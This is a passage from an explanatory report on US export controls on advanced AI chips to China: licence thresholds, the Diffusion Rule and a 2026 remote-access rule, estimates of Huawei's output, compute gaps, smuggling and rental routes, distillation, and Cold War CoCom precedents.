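| H100 | 989 trillion | 15,824 | 814 mm² | 19.4 |
| H20 | 148 trillion | 2,368 | 814 mm² | 2.9 |

The A100, Nvidia's previous flagship, is only 4 per cent above the processing threshold BIS set. Nvidia responded with versions of the A100 and H100 for China, the A800 and H800, which kept almost all the processing power but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes a second.

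In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) dropped the data-exchange threshold and introduced performance density (Mondaq, *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*, 2023), which is a chip's total processing performance (TPP) divided by its area in square millimetres. From 17 November 2023 (BIS, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, 2023), a data-centre chip needed a licence if its TPP was at least 4,800, or if its TPP was at least 1,600 and its density at least 5.92. Without the density test, a manufacturer could have split one powerful processor into several small ones, each below 4,800. A second tier, with lighter requirements for some sales, covered chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2.

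Nvidia designed the H20 to fall just short of this second tier. Its TPP of 2,368 is below 2,400, and its density of 2.9 is below 3.2.

The formula measures arithmetic and does not account for memory. The H20 reads about 4 terabytes a second from its memory, so it takes about 20 milliseconds per token to read an 80-gigabyte model, compared with 24 for the H100. The H100 is far better for training and for serving many users at once, but the H20, which at first needed no licence, could be slightly faster when serving one user. In April 2025 BIS told Nvidia by letter that the H20 needed a licence, though the government later allowed sales.

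### Chipmaking tools, American know-how and memory

The October 2022 rule also covered chipmaking tools, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) revised those controls a year later. According to Mondaq, the additions were apparently meant to match restrictions that Japan and the Netherlands had recently adopted.

BIS controls tools in two ways. It lists particular machines that need a licence for China. It also requires a licence for otherwise ordinary items, including spare parts, when the seller knows they are going to a Chinese fab that makes advanced chips. "Advanced" has a technical definition, which BIS updated in December 2024. Holland & Knight (2024), a law firm, lists the criteria:

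- Logic chips, which do the processing, count if they use a production process of 16/14 nanometres or less, or transistors that rise above the surface of the wafer.
- Flash memory, which stores data, counts if it has 128 layers or more.
- Working memory (DRAM) counts if, for example, each memory cell takes up less than 0.0019 square micrometres.

Because the United States restricts equipment according to what a fab makes, China can keep buying tools for older chips, such as those in cars and appliances. But the seller then has to know which chips the customer is making, and the same etching machine can often be used for both older and advanced chips. A company that wants the machine has a reason to understate how advanced its chips will be.

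Chipmaking machines also need constant adjustment and repair by specialists. Since October 2022, "US persons" have needed a licence to help Chinese fabs develop or make advanced chips, even if every item involved is foreign. The term covers American companies, citizens and permanent residents, and anyone in the United States. The licence requirement can make machines that a Chinese fab already owns less useful. In 2023 BIS relaxed it for Americans who work for companies based in the United States or closely allied countries, so a Dutch toolmaker, for example, would not have to keep its American engineers away from its Chinese business.

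In December 2024 BIS began requiring licences for high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that moves more than 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre, which included every type then in production. The limit applies to memory sold separately. Once a manufacturer has mounted the memory beside a processor, the processor's TPP and performance density determine whether the product needs a licence. Nvidia could therefore sell the H20 in China with fast memory that a Chinese chip designer could not buy separately.

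The stated aims of the controls had broadened by December 2024. In 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said it was restricting technologies that China could use to modernise its military. The December 2024 package aimed to delay China's advanced AI and impair its domestic chip industry, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* (2024). BIS still justified both sets of aims on national security grounds, but the 2024 aims are much broader because a Chinese chip industry would serve mostly civilian customers.

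### Reaching companies outside the United States

The Entity List names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive items under American controls, often including items that others in their country can buy without one. BIS added the telecommunications company Huawei in 2019 and SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, in 2020. In October 2023 it added the Chinese AI chip designers Biren and Moore Threads and their subsidiaries, a total of 13 entities.

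Neither designer owned a fab, so both depended on foundries, which make chips for other companies. BIS gave both designers a designation known as "footnote 4". As Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* explains, a foundry then needs a BIS licence before it can send them finished chips.

The foreign direct product rule lets BIS control chips that foreign foundries make with American technology. Suppose TSMC makes a chip in Taiwan for a Chinese designer. The chip has never been in the United States and may contain no American parts, but BIS requires a licence because TSMC made it with American software and tools. Every leading-edge fab uses American tools, so the rule could cover almost any advanced chip. TSMC could refuse to comply, but it would risk penalties and the loss of equipment it can't replace.

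The Bureau of Industry and Security has written several versions of the foreign direct product rule for different products and customers. *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) added two more, one for chipmaking equipment made abroad and one for certain companies on the Entity List. The same principle brings Korean high-bandwidth memory (HBM) under American control.

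A foundry can still be deceived about what it is making, or for whom. So in January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) told foundries and chip packagers to presume that certain advanced logic chips were restricted AI chips. A BIS notice (2026) describes three ways to overcome the presumption, which rely on approved designers, approved packaging companies, or designers that meet set criteria and count as "authorised".

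### The Diffusion Rule

These controls still left many places where Chinese companies could rent the chips they could not buy. In January 2025, on ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, the chip analyst Dylan Patel said that ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, was a top customer of Oracle, Google and other cloud companies. He also said that Malaysia had been adding around three gigawatts of data-centre capacity within a few years, about as much as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024, and that much of the new capacity was for Chinese companies.

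A week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have required a licence to export advanced AI chips to any country, with different treatment for three groups of countries. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) lists 18 close allies and partners, including Japan, Taiwan and the United Kingdom, that could have bought chips without a licence. Countries under American arms embargoes, such as China, faced a presumption of denial. Most others could have expected approval up to a national cap of 790 million TPP through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s.

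Small buyers were allowed 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. Large American cloud companies could have obtained one authorisation to build data centres in most of the world if they kept at least 75 per cent of their controlled chips in the United States and allied countries, and no more than 7 per cent in any one country outside that group. The rule also introduced a control on the unpublished weights (the learned parameters) of the most advanced AI models.

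The rule was therefore intended to decide where in the world AI would develop, as well as to keep chips from China. It also meant rationing chips for countries that had done nothing to help China, and companies and foreign governments protested. Companies had to comply from 15 May 2025, but BIS never enforced the rule. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025) reports that the Trump administration told BIS officials in May not to enforce it.

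BIS replaced it only with warnings. It said that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere risked violating American rules, and that sellers should suspect a military-intelligence or weapons use when supplying computing to train AI models for Chinese companies. As a result, according to the National Law Review, Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the best AI chips but apparently could rent time on them in neighbouring countries.

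### The November 2026 rule on rented computing

BIS announced its replacement on 15 November 2026 and filed it for public inspection the next day. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on publication in the Federal Register on 19 November. It uses the term "Super Intelligence" throughout because an executive order replaced "artificial intelligence" with that term, so it covers ordinary AI. The rule also formally rescinds most of the Diffusion Rule.

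Its main provision requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre abroad if the supplier knows that the data centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million aggregate TPP to companies based in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo. There are 22 such countries, including China, Russia and Iran, according to Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026). The rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in one of these places, so a Chinese firm can't avoid it by renting through a subsidiary in Singapore.

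Aggregate TPP is the sum over all the chips involved. For H100s or H200s,

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 757.96,

so the 758th chip crosses the threshold. By the National Law Review's figures, 334 of Nvidia's newer B200s would also do it, as would five racks of 72 B200s each.

This limit is low, since 758 H100s would need roughly seven and a half months to train the model in the earlier example, which 10,000 could train in about 17 days. Those 758 chips would draw around 1.1 megawatts with cooling, whereas the 2025 guidance told exporters to look more closely at data centres above 10 megawatts. A Chinese company could still rent smaller amounts from several unrelated data centres, but it would struggle to combine them into one large training run. Data centres that share work and data as a single system count together towards the limit, even if they are far apart.

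The control also applies to indirect use. If a Singaporean company rents the chips and uses them to train or supply a model for a Chinese company, the computing counts as Chinese use. Suppliers must obtain evidence of how a data centre screens its customers, including who owns or controls them. If the data centre won't provide this information, BIS presumes the supplier knows of a prohibited use unless the supplier can resolve the doubt.

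A data centre that bought its chips lawfully also needs a licence if it later takes on Chinese customers above the threshold. BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer, even if the chips have not moved. Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) notes that this binds an operator who took no part in the original shipment. Reviewers consider applications case by case, so the rule's effect on Chinese renting abroad will depend on how many licences BIS grants.

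The exemption for "commercial recommender systems" covers software that ranks or suggests products and content, such as the videos in a social media feed. The supplier has to report the arrangement, and the computing must be used for nothing else. ByteDance could therefore rent chips to choose which videos TikTok users see, but it could not also run a chatbot on the same machines.

The five-country provision applies to the chips themselves, whoever uses them. BIS now requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where it sees a higher-than-normal risk that they will be diverted to forbidden users. BIS can add other countries to the list. Buyers with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if their suppliers send BIS monthly reports of the products, quantities and companies involved. This gives American cloud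 companies an advantage over local ones, though the American companies still need a licence if they serve Chinese customers above the threshold. The United Arab Emirates has a separate arrangement with an exception for preapproved companies, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

BIS also made it harder for foundries to overcome the presumption that an advanced chip is restricted. This affects companies outside China too. Holland & Knight points out that Israeli designers can't qualify as "authorised", so those BIS hasn't specifically approved face immediate disruption.

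Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the transition. Qualifying shipments already in transit had 30 days to arrive under the old rules. Data centres already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027 and could revise the rule afterwards, but companies must comply in the meantime.

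The rule still leaves one large gap, because it regulates exports and data centres abroad and so does not cover a Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia or Texas. American authorities can more easily watch and investigate a data centre at home, which may be a reason to treat it differently, but the computing is just as useful to the customer.

### Legal doubts and pending bills

BIS may not have the authority for everything in the rule. It had previously advised that its regulations did not cover providing computing power, because the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had also supported a bill to give it power over remote access, which suggests that it thought it needed the legislation. BIS probably has a stronger legal case for attaching conditions to a new shipment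 of chips than for treating a new rental contract as a "transfer" of chips that have not moved. Either would be difficult to challenge in court, because the 2018 law underlying the controls exempts them from most of the judicial review that other regulations face.

BIS has also reinterpreted its October 2023 rule, which required a licence for chips sent to third countries "for an entity" based in China. It now says the rule always covered data centres where a Chinese company used more than half of the computing, and that companies that violated it should report themselves. On BIS's reading, some companies that relied on the earlier advice may have broken the law without knowing it.

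The rule's origin was also unusual. The Bureau of Industry and Security's own announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), says the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale takes this as a sign that the government was divided over whether to issue it.

The Remote Access Security Act, which BIS had supported, would settle much of the question by extending the 2018 law to cloud computing. The bill had some support in both parties but had not become law when BIS issued the rule. It will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027.

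Other proposals deal with enforcement and chipmaking tools. In May 2025, Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, a bill to require that exported AI chips carry a means of confirming their location. A June 2026 draft amendment published by the House Rules Committee (2026) would direct government departments to identify chipmaking equipment and components that China and other "countries of concern" can't produce in high volume at comparable quality. Its examples include light sources for deep-ultraviolet lithography, optics, and the electrostatic chucks that hold a wafer in place. Controls on such components could make it harder for Chinese toolmakers to build substitutes for the machines BIS already restricts.

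## What the restrictions have achieved and how they leak

The restrictions have limited the chips China can make far more than the models Chinese companies build. Those companies also use chips they bought before the rules tightened, smuggled in afterwards or rented abroad. They can also learn from American models without owning the chips those models depend on.

### Chips China can make

Huawei designs China's leading AI chips, the Ascend series, and relies increasingly on SMIC to manufacture them. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware and models, estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million Ascends in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. It expects Nvidia to produce 5.9 million chips in 2026, most of them far more powerful. Huawei's output would have as much processing power, on paper, as 880,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and Nvidia's would have as much as 23 million. Huawei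 would produce less than 4 per cent as much compute as Nvidia, or 6 per cent at the top of Epoch AI's range.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is what Huawei lacks most, so Epoch AI worked out how many chips each source of memory could support:

| Ascend chip | Units in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese |
| 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled |
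| 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

Only about one chip in six would use Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and Epoch AI expects the stockpile of foreign HBM to run out in 2026. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei might make about 1 million H100-equivalents a year by 2028, roughly 1 per cent of Nvidia's output by then.

That forecast already assumes that CXMT, China's largest memory maker, raises its HBM production from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 in 2028. In 2026, Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable HBM as Chinese suppliers can give Huawei, and it gets 2.7 times as much processing power from each gigabyte. Together, these give Nvidia about 200 times the total processing power that Huawei could produce with Chinese HBM. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much HBM by 2028 and to get 9 times as much processing power from each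 gigabyte, for a total gap of about 100 times. Huawei's weaker processors would then hold it back nearly as much as its shortage of memory.

The processors are weak partly because SMIC can't buy EUV machines. It fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, half as many as TSMC does for Nvidia's newest chips. Huawei has also had to design around defects in SMIC's chips. The 910C uses two pieces of silicon of about 665 square millimetres each, and the 950 uses two of about 400. If defects fall at random with an average of D per square centimetre, the share of flawless pieces with area A is e^(−DA). At an illustrative 0.2 defects per square centimetre, 26 per cent of the larger pieces would be flawless, compared with 45 per cent of the smaller ones.

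The restrictions on chipmaking tools have held up better than the other restrictions. Huawei's finished 950 chip performs about 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, for a total processing performance (TPP) of 8,000. That is about half the TPP of Nvidia's H100, which went on sale in 2022. Epoch AI expects Huawei to stay three to four years behind Nvidia until at least 2030, because China probably won't have its own advanced lithography machines before then.

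Other estimates are lower. The Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, cites a calculation by the Institute for Progress that Huawei's 2026 output will be 1 to 2 per cent of American production, a total that includes other companies' chips as well as Nvidia's. *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* (Bresnick, 2026) gives a figure of less than 1 per cent, counting only Huawei's newest chips.

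Huawei tries to compensate by connecting more chips. Its current system links 384 Ascends, compared with 72 chips in Nvidia's standard rack, and it plans to ship one with 8,192 by the end of 2026. In a system that large, chips at opposite ends share crowded connections, so real performance will depend heavily on software, where Huawei is also behind. When the Chinese company DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascends, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they never completed a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. DeepSeek plans to try again in 2027 with its V5 model, as Singh reports in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*.

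### Compute China can use

American data centres have received 72 per cent of the world's AI compute since 2022 and Chinese ones about 10 per cent, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which bases these figures on customs records and domestic production. China's share is larger than Huawei's output would suggest because Chinese companies legally bought Nvidia chips for years, including versions Nvidia designed to comply with the rules.

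Customs records show where chips go, not who uses them, so a chip in Malaysia that a Chinese company rents counts as Malaysian. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* includes rented and smuggled chips and puts China's total at 2.8 million H100-equivalents (90 per cent confidence range 1.8 million to 4.8 million), or about an eighth of the world's supply. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, counts ownership and projects that China will own less than 5 per cent as much compute as America in 2026. The American advantage could therefore be from about sevenfold to more than twentyfold, depending on what is included.

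Epoch AI estimated in May 2025 that China had 15 per cent of the world's AI computing clusters. Its current figure is lower, but it has since changed its method, so the difference doesn't show that China's share has fallen.

The controls are also not the only cause of the gap. China's six leading AI companies earn about 10 per cent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together, by Epoch AI's estimate, so they would probably have bought fewer chips even without the controls. But they want more than they can get. The Hudson Institute notes that leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have complained publicly of shortages, and black-market buyers may pay one and a half to two times the normal price, a premium they wouldn't pay if the controls had no effect.

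### How far behind Chinese models are

RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* predicted in spring 2025 that Chinese models would probably match American ones that year, while the United States kept a large advantage in total compute. By some measures, Chinese models nearly caught up. The website *US vs China* reports that the Stanford AI Index for 2026 found a gap of 2.7 percentage points between the best American and Chinese models, down from between 17.5 and 31.6 points in early 2023.

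Percentages can make a lead look smaller than it is. When the best models get nearly every question right, a better model can score only slightly higher, so 2.7 points might represent weeks of progress or a year. Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many tests, can be used to measure the gap in months. On that index, Chinese models trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025, with a range of four to 14 months.

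Some studies compare open-weight models with closed ones, rather than Chinese models with American ones. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters so that others can run and alter it, while a closed model stays on its owner's computers. An earlier Stanford AI Index found that the gap between the two kinds had shrunk from 8 per cent to 1.7 per cent on some tests. Such figures don't directly measure the gap between the countries, because American companies also publish open models and some Chinese companies keep theirs closed. People often cite them as evidence about China anyway, since Chinese companies now make many of the strongest open models. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, is relevant to both comparisons because it is an open Chinese model that came close to the leading closed models.

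These comparisons cover only models that outsiders can test. If American companies hold back their best systems for longer than Chinese companies do, the true lag is longer than the measured one.

### From a compute gap to a lag

Suppose the United States has k times as much compute as China, and both countries' compute grows by a factor of g each year. China will reach today's American level after L years, when g^L = k. Therefore

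L = ln k ÷ ln g.

If k is 7 and compute grows fivefold a year, roughly the recent pace for the largest training runs, the lag is a little over 14 months. Algorithms also improve, so the same chips achieve more each year. If that improvement is threefold a year and spreads to China immediately, effective compute grows fifteenfold a year and the lag falls to about nine months.

| Yearly growth | Lag in months if k = 7 | Lag in months if k = 20 |
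|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 25.5 | 39.2 |
| 5-fold | 14.5 | 22.3 |
| 15-fold | 8.6 | 13.3 |

The slowest of these rates is the actual growth since 2024 in the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Faster growth shortens the lag because China needs less time to multiply its compute by seven, but the gap is still sevenfold. A shorter lag does not always mean a weaker lead, because in a fast-moving field models can improve as much in nine months as they once did in two years. If data-centre construction slowed in both America and China, China's lag in months would lengthen.

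The measured average of seven months is shorter than any of these results. One reason is that a country's total compute doesn't by itself determine the size of its largest training run. Epoch AI points out that most of the world's AI compute probably doesn't go to the leading AI developers. It is used to serve users, rank videos and train smaller models. A country with a seventh of a rival's compute can still match the rival's largest run if it devotes a large enough share to one project, though this leaves less for its researchers' experiments and its companies' customers.

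Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) describes a data centre in Inner Mongolia with about 81,000 H100-equivalents. That is 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. At 40 per cent of its theoretical speed, Horinger could still complete the 6 × 10²⁴-operation training run from the earlier example in about two days. A run a hundred times larger would take seven months, so Horinger's size would limit training at the frontier.

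The formula can also be used to compare leaks by how much they shorten the lag. A leak that multiplies China's compute by m shortens it by ln m ÷ ln g years. With fivefold annual growth, doubling China's compute would shorten the lag by about five months.

### Stockpiled and smuggled chips

The simplest way around a restriction is to buy before it takes effect. Chinese firms accumulated more than 10 million stacks of foreign HBM before Washington restricted sales in December 2024, enough for one to two million Ascend chips. They also bought nearly $18 billion of Nvidia's H20 chips between the H20's introduction in 2024 and the American licence requirement of April 2025. These purchases were legal, as was DeepSeek's purchase of the H800s it used to train its V3 and R1 models. But stockpiles run out, and a government can prevent new ones by giving less warning.

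Smuggling can continue indefinitely. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's compute. The 90 per cent range runs from 290,000, which would make smuggling a useful supplement, to 1.6 million, which would make it the source of most of China's AI compute.

Epoch AI made this estimate in two ways. It first added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say left legitimate supply chains, a total of nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. It then adjusted for false allegations, shipments that never reached China, and undetected smuggling. Its middle assumption was that investigators detect a quarter of the trade, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. The adjusted estimate had a median of about 530,000. Separately, it multiplied the number of dealers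 in China by the volume each might sell and got about 700,000. Reporters can find these dealers because selling restricted chips is not illegal inside China, so the dealers advertise.

The agreement between the two methods is somewhat reassuring, but both rely on guesses about what went undetected. Epoch AI averaged random draws from the two, which narrows the range, so some of the apparent precision comes from the averaging. Two cases also account for about nine-tenths of the alleged diversion.

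In the larger case, the Justice Department has charged several employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company, which allegedly sent them on to China. Prosecutors allege that $510 million worth arrived there in April and May 2025, and other passages in the indictment suggest they believe at least half of the $2.5 billion worth reached China. Trade records offer some independent support for smuggling on this scale. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

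If smuggled chips make up a third of China's compute, China has 1.5 times as much compute as it would without them. At fivefold annual growth in compute, that shortens China's lag by about three months.

### The Megaspeed affair

Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, is the other large case. It began as the overseas arm of a Chinese video game developer and became one of Nvidia's customers and cloud partners. It imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors between 2023 and November 2025, according to a Bloomberg investigation quoted by Epoch AI, but Nvidia's inventory of Megaspeed's sites found only about 86,000. Nobody has publicly accounted for the difference. Epoch AI's estimate allows that none of the missing chips may have gone to China.

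The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began investigating Megaspeed in late 2024. Singapore opened its own inquiry in February 2025, questioned the company's former chief executive, Alice Huang, and withheld her passport. According to HeadTopics' *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in 2025*, the authorities there suspected that she had played down her role at the company but found insufficient evidence of a crime. Megaspeed says its business is lawful and has hired outside lawyers to investigate.

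In October 2026, The New York Times reported that American intelligence agencies had found a close relationship between Alice Huang and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who is not related to her, and had determined that she was passing information to Beijing. Beijing denies this, and the American attorney general said in November that the Justice Department had not concluded whether she was a spy. On 8 November, Jensen Huang told employees that he had been unfaithful to his wife, but he did not name anyone. Reports of a separate relationship with an Nvidia executive followed, according to the Tribune's *What we know after Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia CEO*.

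Huang resigned on 12 November. Nvidia gave no reason in its announcement, according to Mint's *Jensen Huang resigns*, and appointed its finance chief, Colette Kress, as interim chief executive. Days earlier, the company had said it had no reason to believe anyone had compromised national security or its own secrets, but it had not finished its review. No court or government has publicly established that Megaspeed sent chips to China, or that the relationship affected Nvidia's sales. Critics have faulted the Commerce Department for leaving Megaspeed off the Entity List, since the department could restrict Megaspeed's purchases without a criminal conviction.

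### Rented computing

Until BIS introduced its November 2026 rule on rented computing, Chinese companies had little need to smuggle chips if they could use them in another country. Alibaba and ByteDance trained models in leased foreign data centres, which TechSpot described as a central way for Chinese companies to get advanced Nvidia hardware legally. Washington may have tolerated this deliberately. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggests that cloud rental let American officials see what Chinese companies were doing, kept customers for American providers, and let Washington threaten to cut off Chinese companies' access.

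The amount of compute China gets through remote access is hard to measure because cloud companies rarely disclose what each customer uses. Singh cites Nikkei Asia figures in which the Institute for Progress estimates that remote access could provide a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. King considers the true amount unknown, but calculates that even a modest share of American cloud capacity could already add more than 60 per cent to China's compute.

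If rented chips supply a quarter of the total, they add a third to China's other compute, which shortens the lag by about two months in the fivefold case. King's figure of a 60 per cent increase would shorten it by three and a half months. A lab can also rent all its chips in one place, which makes them more useful for a large training run than the same number of smuggled chips scattered among small buyers.

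Renting also makes smuggling harder to prove. In November 2026 Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claimed that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States bars from China. Even if he is right, that doesn't show that anybody broke the law, because the companies could have rented the chips abroad.

### Learning from American models

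In distillation, a developer sends a strong model many questions, collects its answers and worked solutions, and trains its own model to imitate them. This takes far less compute than learning to solve the same problems by trial and error. No chip or file of parameters changes hands, so chip controls don't prevent it. American AI companies have to catch it themselves by monitoring their customers' accounts. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models.

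Anthropic competes with these companies, and its count doesn't measure how much they gained. Distillation can bring a follower closer to the leader but is unlikely, by itself, to put it ahead, because someone has to build the stronger model first. The follower also still needs chips to train its own model and serve customers.

Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, offers a way to think about such routes. In his model, a rival seeking a capability has several independent ways to get it, each with a constant chance of success over time, and their rates add. Suppose a Chinese lab would need two years on average to develop a capability alone, and one year to obtain it through distillation. The rates are 0.5 and 1 a year, so with both routes open the expected wait is

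1 ÷ (0.5 + 1) = 0.67 years,

or eight months. Blocking distillation would extend the wait to two years, while blocking the lab's own research would extend it only to one. These routes are not really independent, since both need compute, but the example shows why a government gains little by closing a slow route while a faster one stays open.

### Did the controls backfire?

Critics argue that Washington gave Huawei customers it could not easily have won by itself. Chinese AI companies preferred Nvidia's chips and software, but once they couldn't rely on Nvidia, more of them had to use Huawei's Ascend chips, report problems and help Huawei fix them. On paper, Huawei has passed Nvidia as the leading source of AI computing power in China. Epoch AI attributes this to a pause in official Nvidia sales after Washington tightened the rules on the H20.

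Sullivan replies that Beijing's drive for self-sufficiency came before the controls. Bresnick agrees, and says it began more than a decade ago. He says the Chinese government is building its own industry while buying as much American computing as it can, and would do so with or without controls. Beijing has told data centres to buy more than half their chips from Chinese producers. When Washington allowed H20 sales again in July 2025, China itself restricted imports of the chip, and by June 2026 it had not approved imports of the more powerful H200. If Beijing were only reacting to a shortage, it would have accepted both chips.

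But China did all this after the controls began, so its actions can't show what Beijing would have done without them. Bresnick argues that China now expects Washington to cut it off at any time, and that a temporary relaxation does not change this. If he is right, lifting the controls would no longer slow China's push, which is a reason to keep them. But the restrictions helped create that expectation, which supports part of the critics' case. The most plausible reading is that Beijing already had the ambition, and the controls added urgency and customers.

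Measured by the quantity of chips, the controls have not backfired so far. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that exporting three million H200s in 2026 would give China more compute than it could make itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. Even in Epoch AI's optimistic scenario, in which Chinese HBM production grows eighteenfold from the end of 2026, Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, fewer than Nvidia is making in 2026. The critics could still be right about the 2030s, when Chinese lithography machines might become available and a protected Huawei might sell chips around the world.

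The evidence on open models is more suggestive than conclusive. In *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026), Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues examined how often developers copied open-source language-model projects to work on them. Around major American policy announcements, weekly copies rose by 0.143 per project among Chinese developers and by 0.012 among American ones. The difference was largest around export controls. After the 2022 rules, Chinese researchers also shifted towards methods that use less compute.

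The comparison with American developers accounts for influences that affected both countries, such as general excitement about AI, but not for those specific to China. For instance, OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in China, which gives developers there another reason to prefer models they can download. Beijing was also encouraging open-source software before the chip controls. Jin and colleagues therefore claim only an association.

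A shortage of chips could still plausibly give a company a commercial reason to publish its model. Without enough chips, it will struggle to serve millions of foreign customers from its own data centres. If it publishes the model, those customers can run it on their own hardware, which in the United States is usually Nvidia's.

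## Keeping allies in line: the Cold War embargo and today's controls

In 2019 the Dutch government, under heavy American pressure, stopped ASML's first sale of an EUV machine to China at the last minute, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). This restriction, the tightest on China's chip industry, therefore depends on the Dutch government, and others depend on the governments of Japan, South Korea and Taiwan.

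The number of governments that have to cooperate depends on whether their companies sell substitutes or complements. Two machines are substitutes if either would do the buyer's job. When one company stops selling, the other takes its orders, so the first loses money without denying China anything. Controls on substitutes therefore work only if both stop selling, and each has to trust the other to do so. If a fab needs both machines, they are complements, and it is enough for one company to stop selling.

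Suppose that three suppliers each have a 5 per cent chance of giving way in any year, independently of one another. If they sell substitutes, the chance that denial lasts ten years is

0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.21.

If they sell complements, denial fails only when all three have given way, and the chance that it lasts is

1 − (1 − 0.95¹⁰)³ ≈ 0.94.

Nobody knows how likely each ally is to keep to an embargo, and allies influence one another's decisions. But a long embargo on goods with several suppliers clearly needs a way to keep every supplier participating. During the Cold War, CoCom served that purpose.

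### CoCom, 1949 to 1994

The United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan ran CoCom as a "gentlemen's agreement" rather than a treaty. Lind and Mastanduno explain in *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) that it was informal because some members wanted to play down their discrimination against the Soviet bloc. Delegates met regularly in Paris to negotiate lists of banned goods, such as computers, telecommunications systems and metalworking machinery. They met in secret and had to agree unanimously (Bown 2023). Each government then enforced the lists under its own laws. The United States had some leverage at first because Western Europe needed American aid, and in 1951 Congress threatened to end aid to countries that shipped strategic goods to the Soviet bloc.

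CoCom's members were strictest with China. After Chinese troops entered the Korean War, they set up a related committee, ChinCom, in 1952 and refused to sell China many goods that they still sold to the Soviet Union. The gap between the two lists was called the China differential. ChinaTalk's *The Cold War History of Export Controls* describes it as a punitive response to the war, whereas CoCom was meant for a long competition with a superpower. The differential made less sense after the 1953 armistice, since China could get some of the goods through the Soviet Union while British and Japanese exporters lost the business. Britain abandoned it in May 1957, and most other members followed. The United States kept its own near-total embargo on China until 1971, but by then the embargo mostly blocked American sales of goods that China could buy from other countries.

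In CoCom's best-known failure, two companies from member countries, Toshiba Machine of Japan and the Norwegian state-owned firm Kongsberg, sold the Soviet Union computer-controlled milling machines in the early 1980s. A Leningrad shipyard used them to make quieter submarine propellers. Toshiba had previously turned the Soviets down but, according to Lind and Mastanduno, changed its mind after learning that French firms were selling them similar equipment. Denial breaks down this way when several suppliers offer substitutes. The damage is hard to measure because some Soviet submarines had become quieter before the machines arrived, but the sale caused an uproar in Washington when it became public in 1987.

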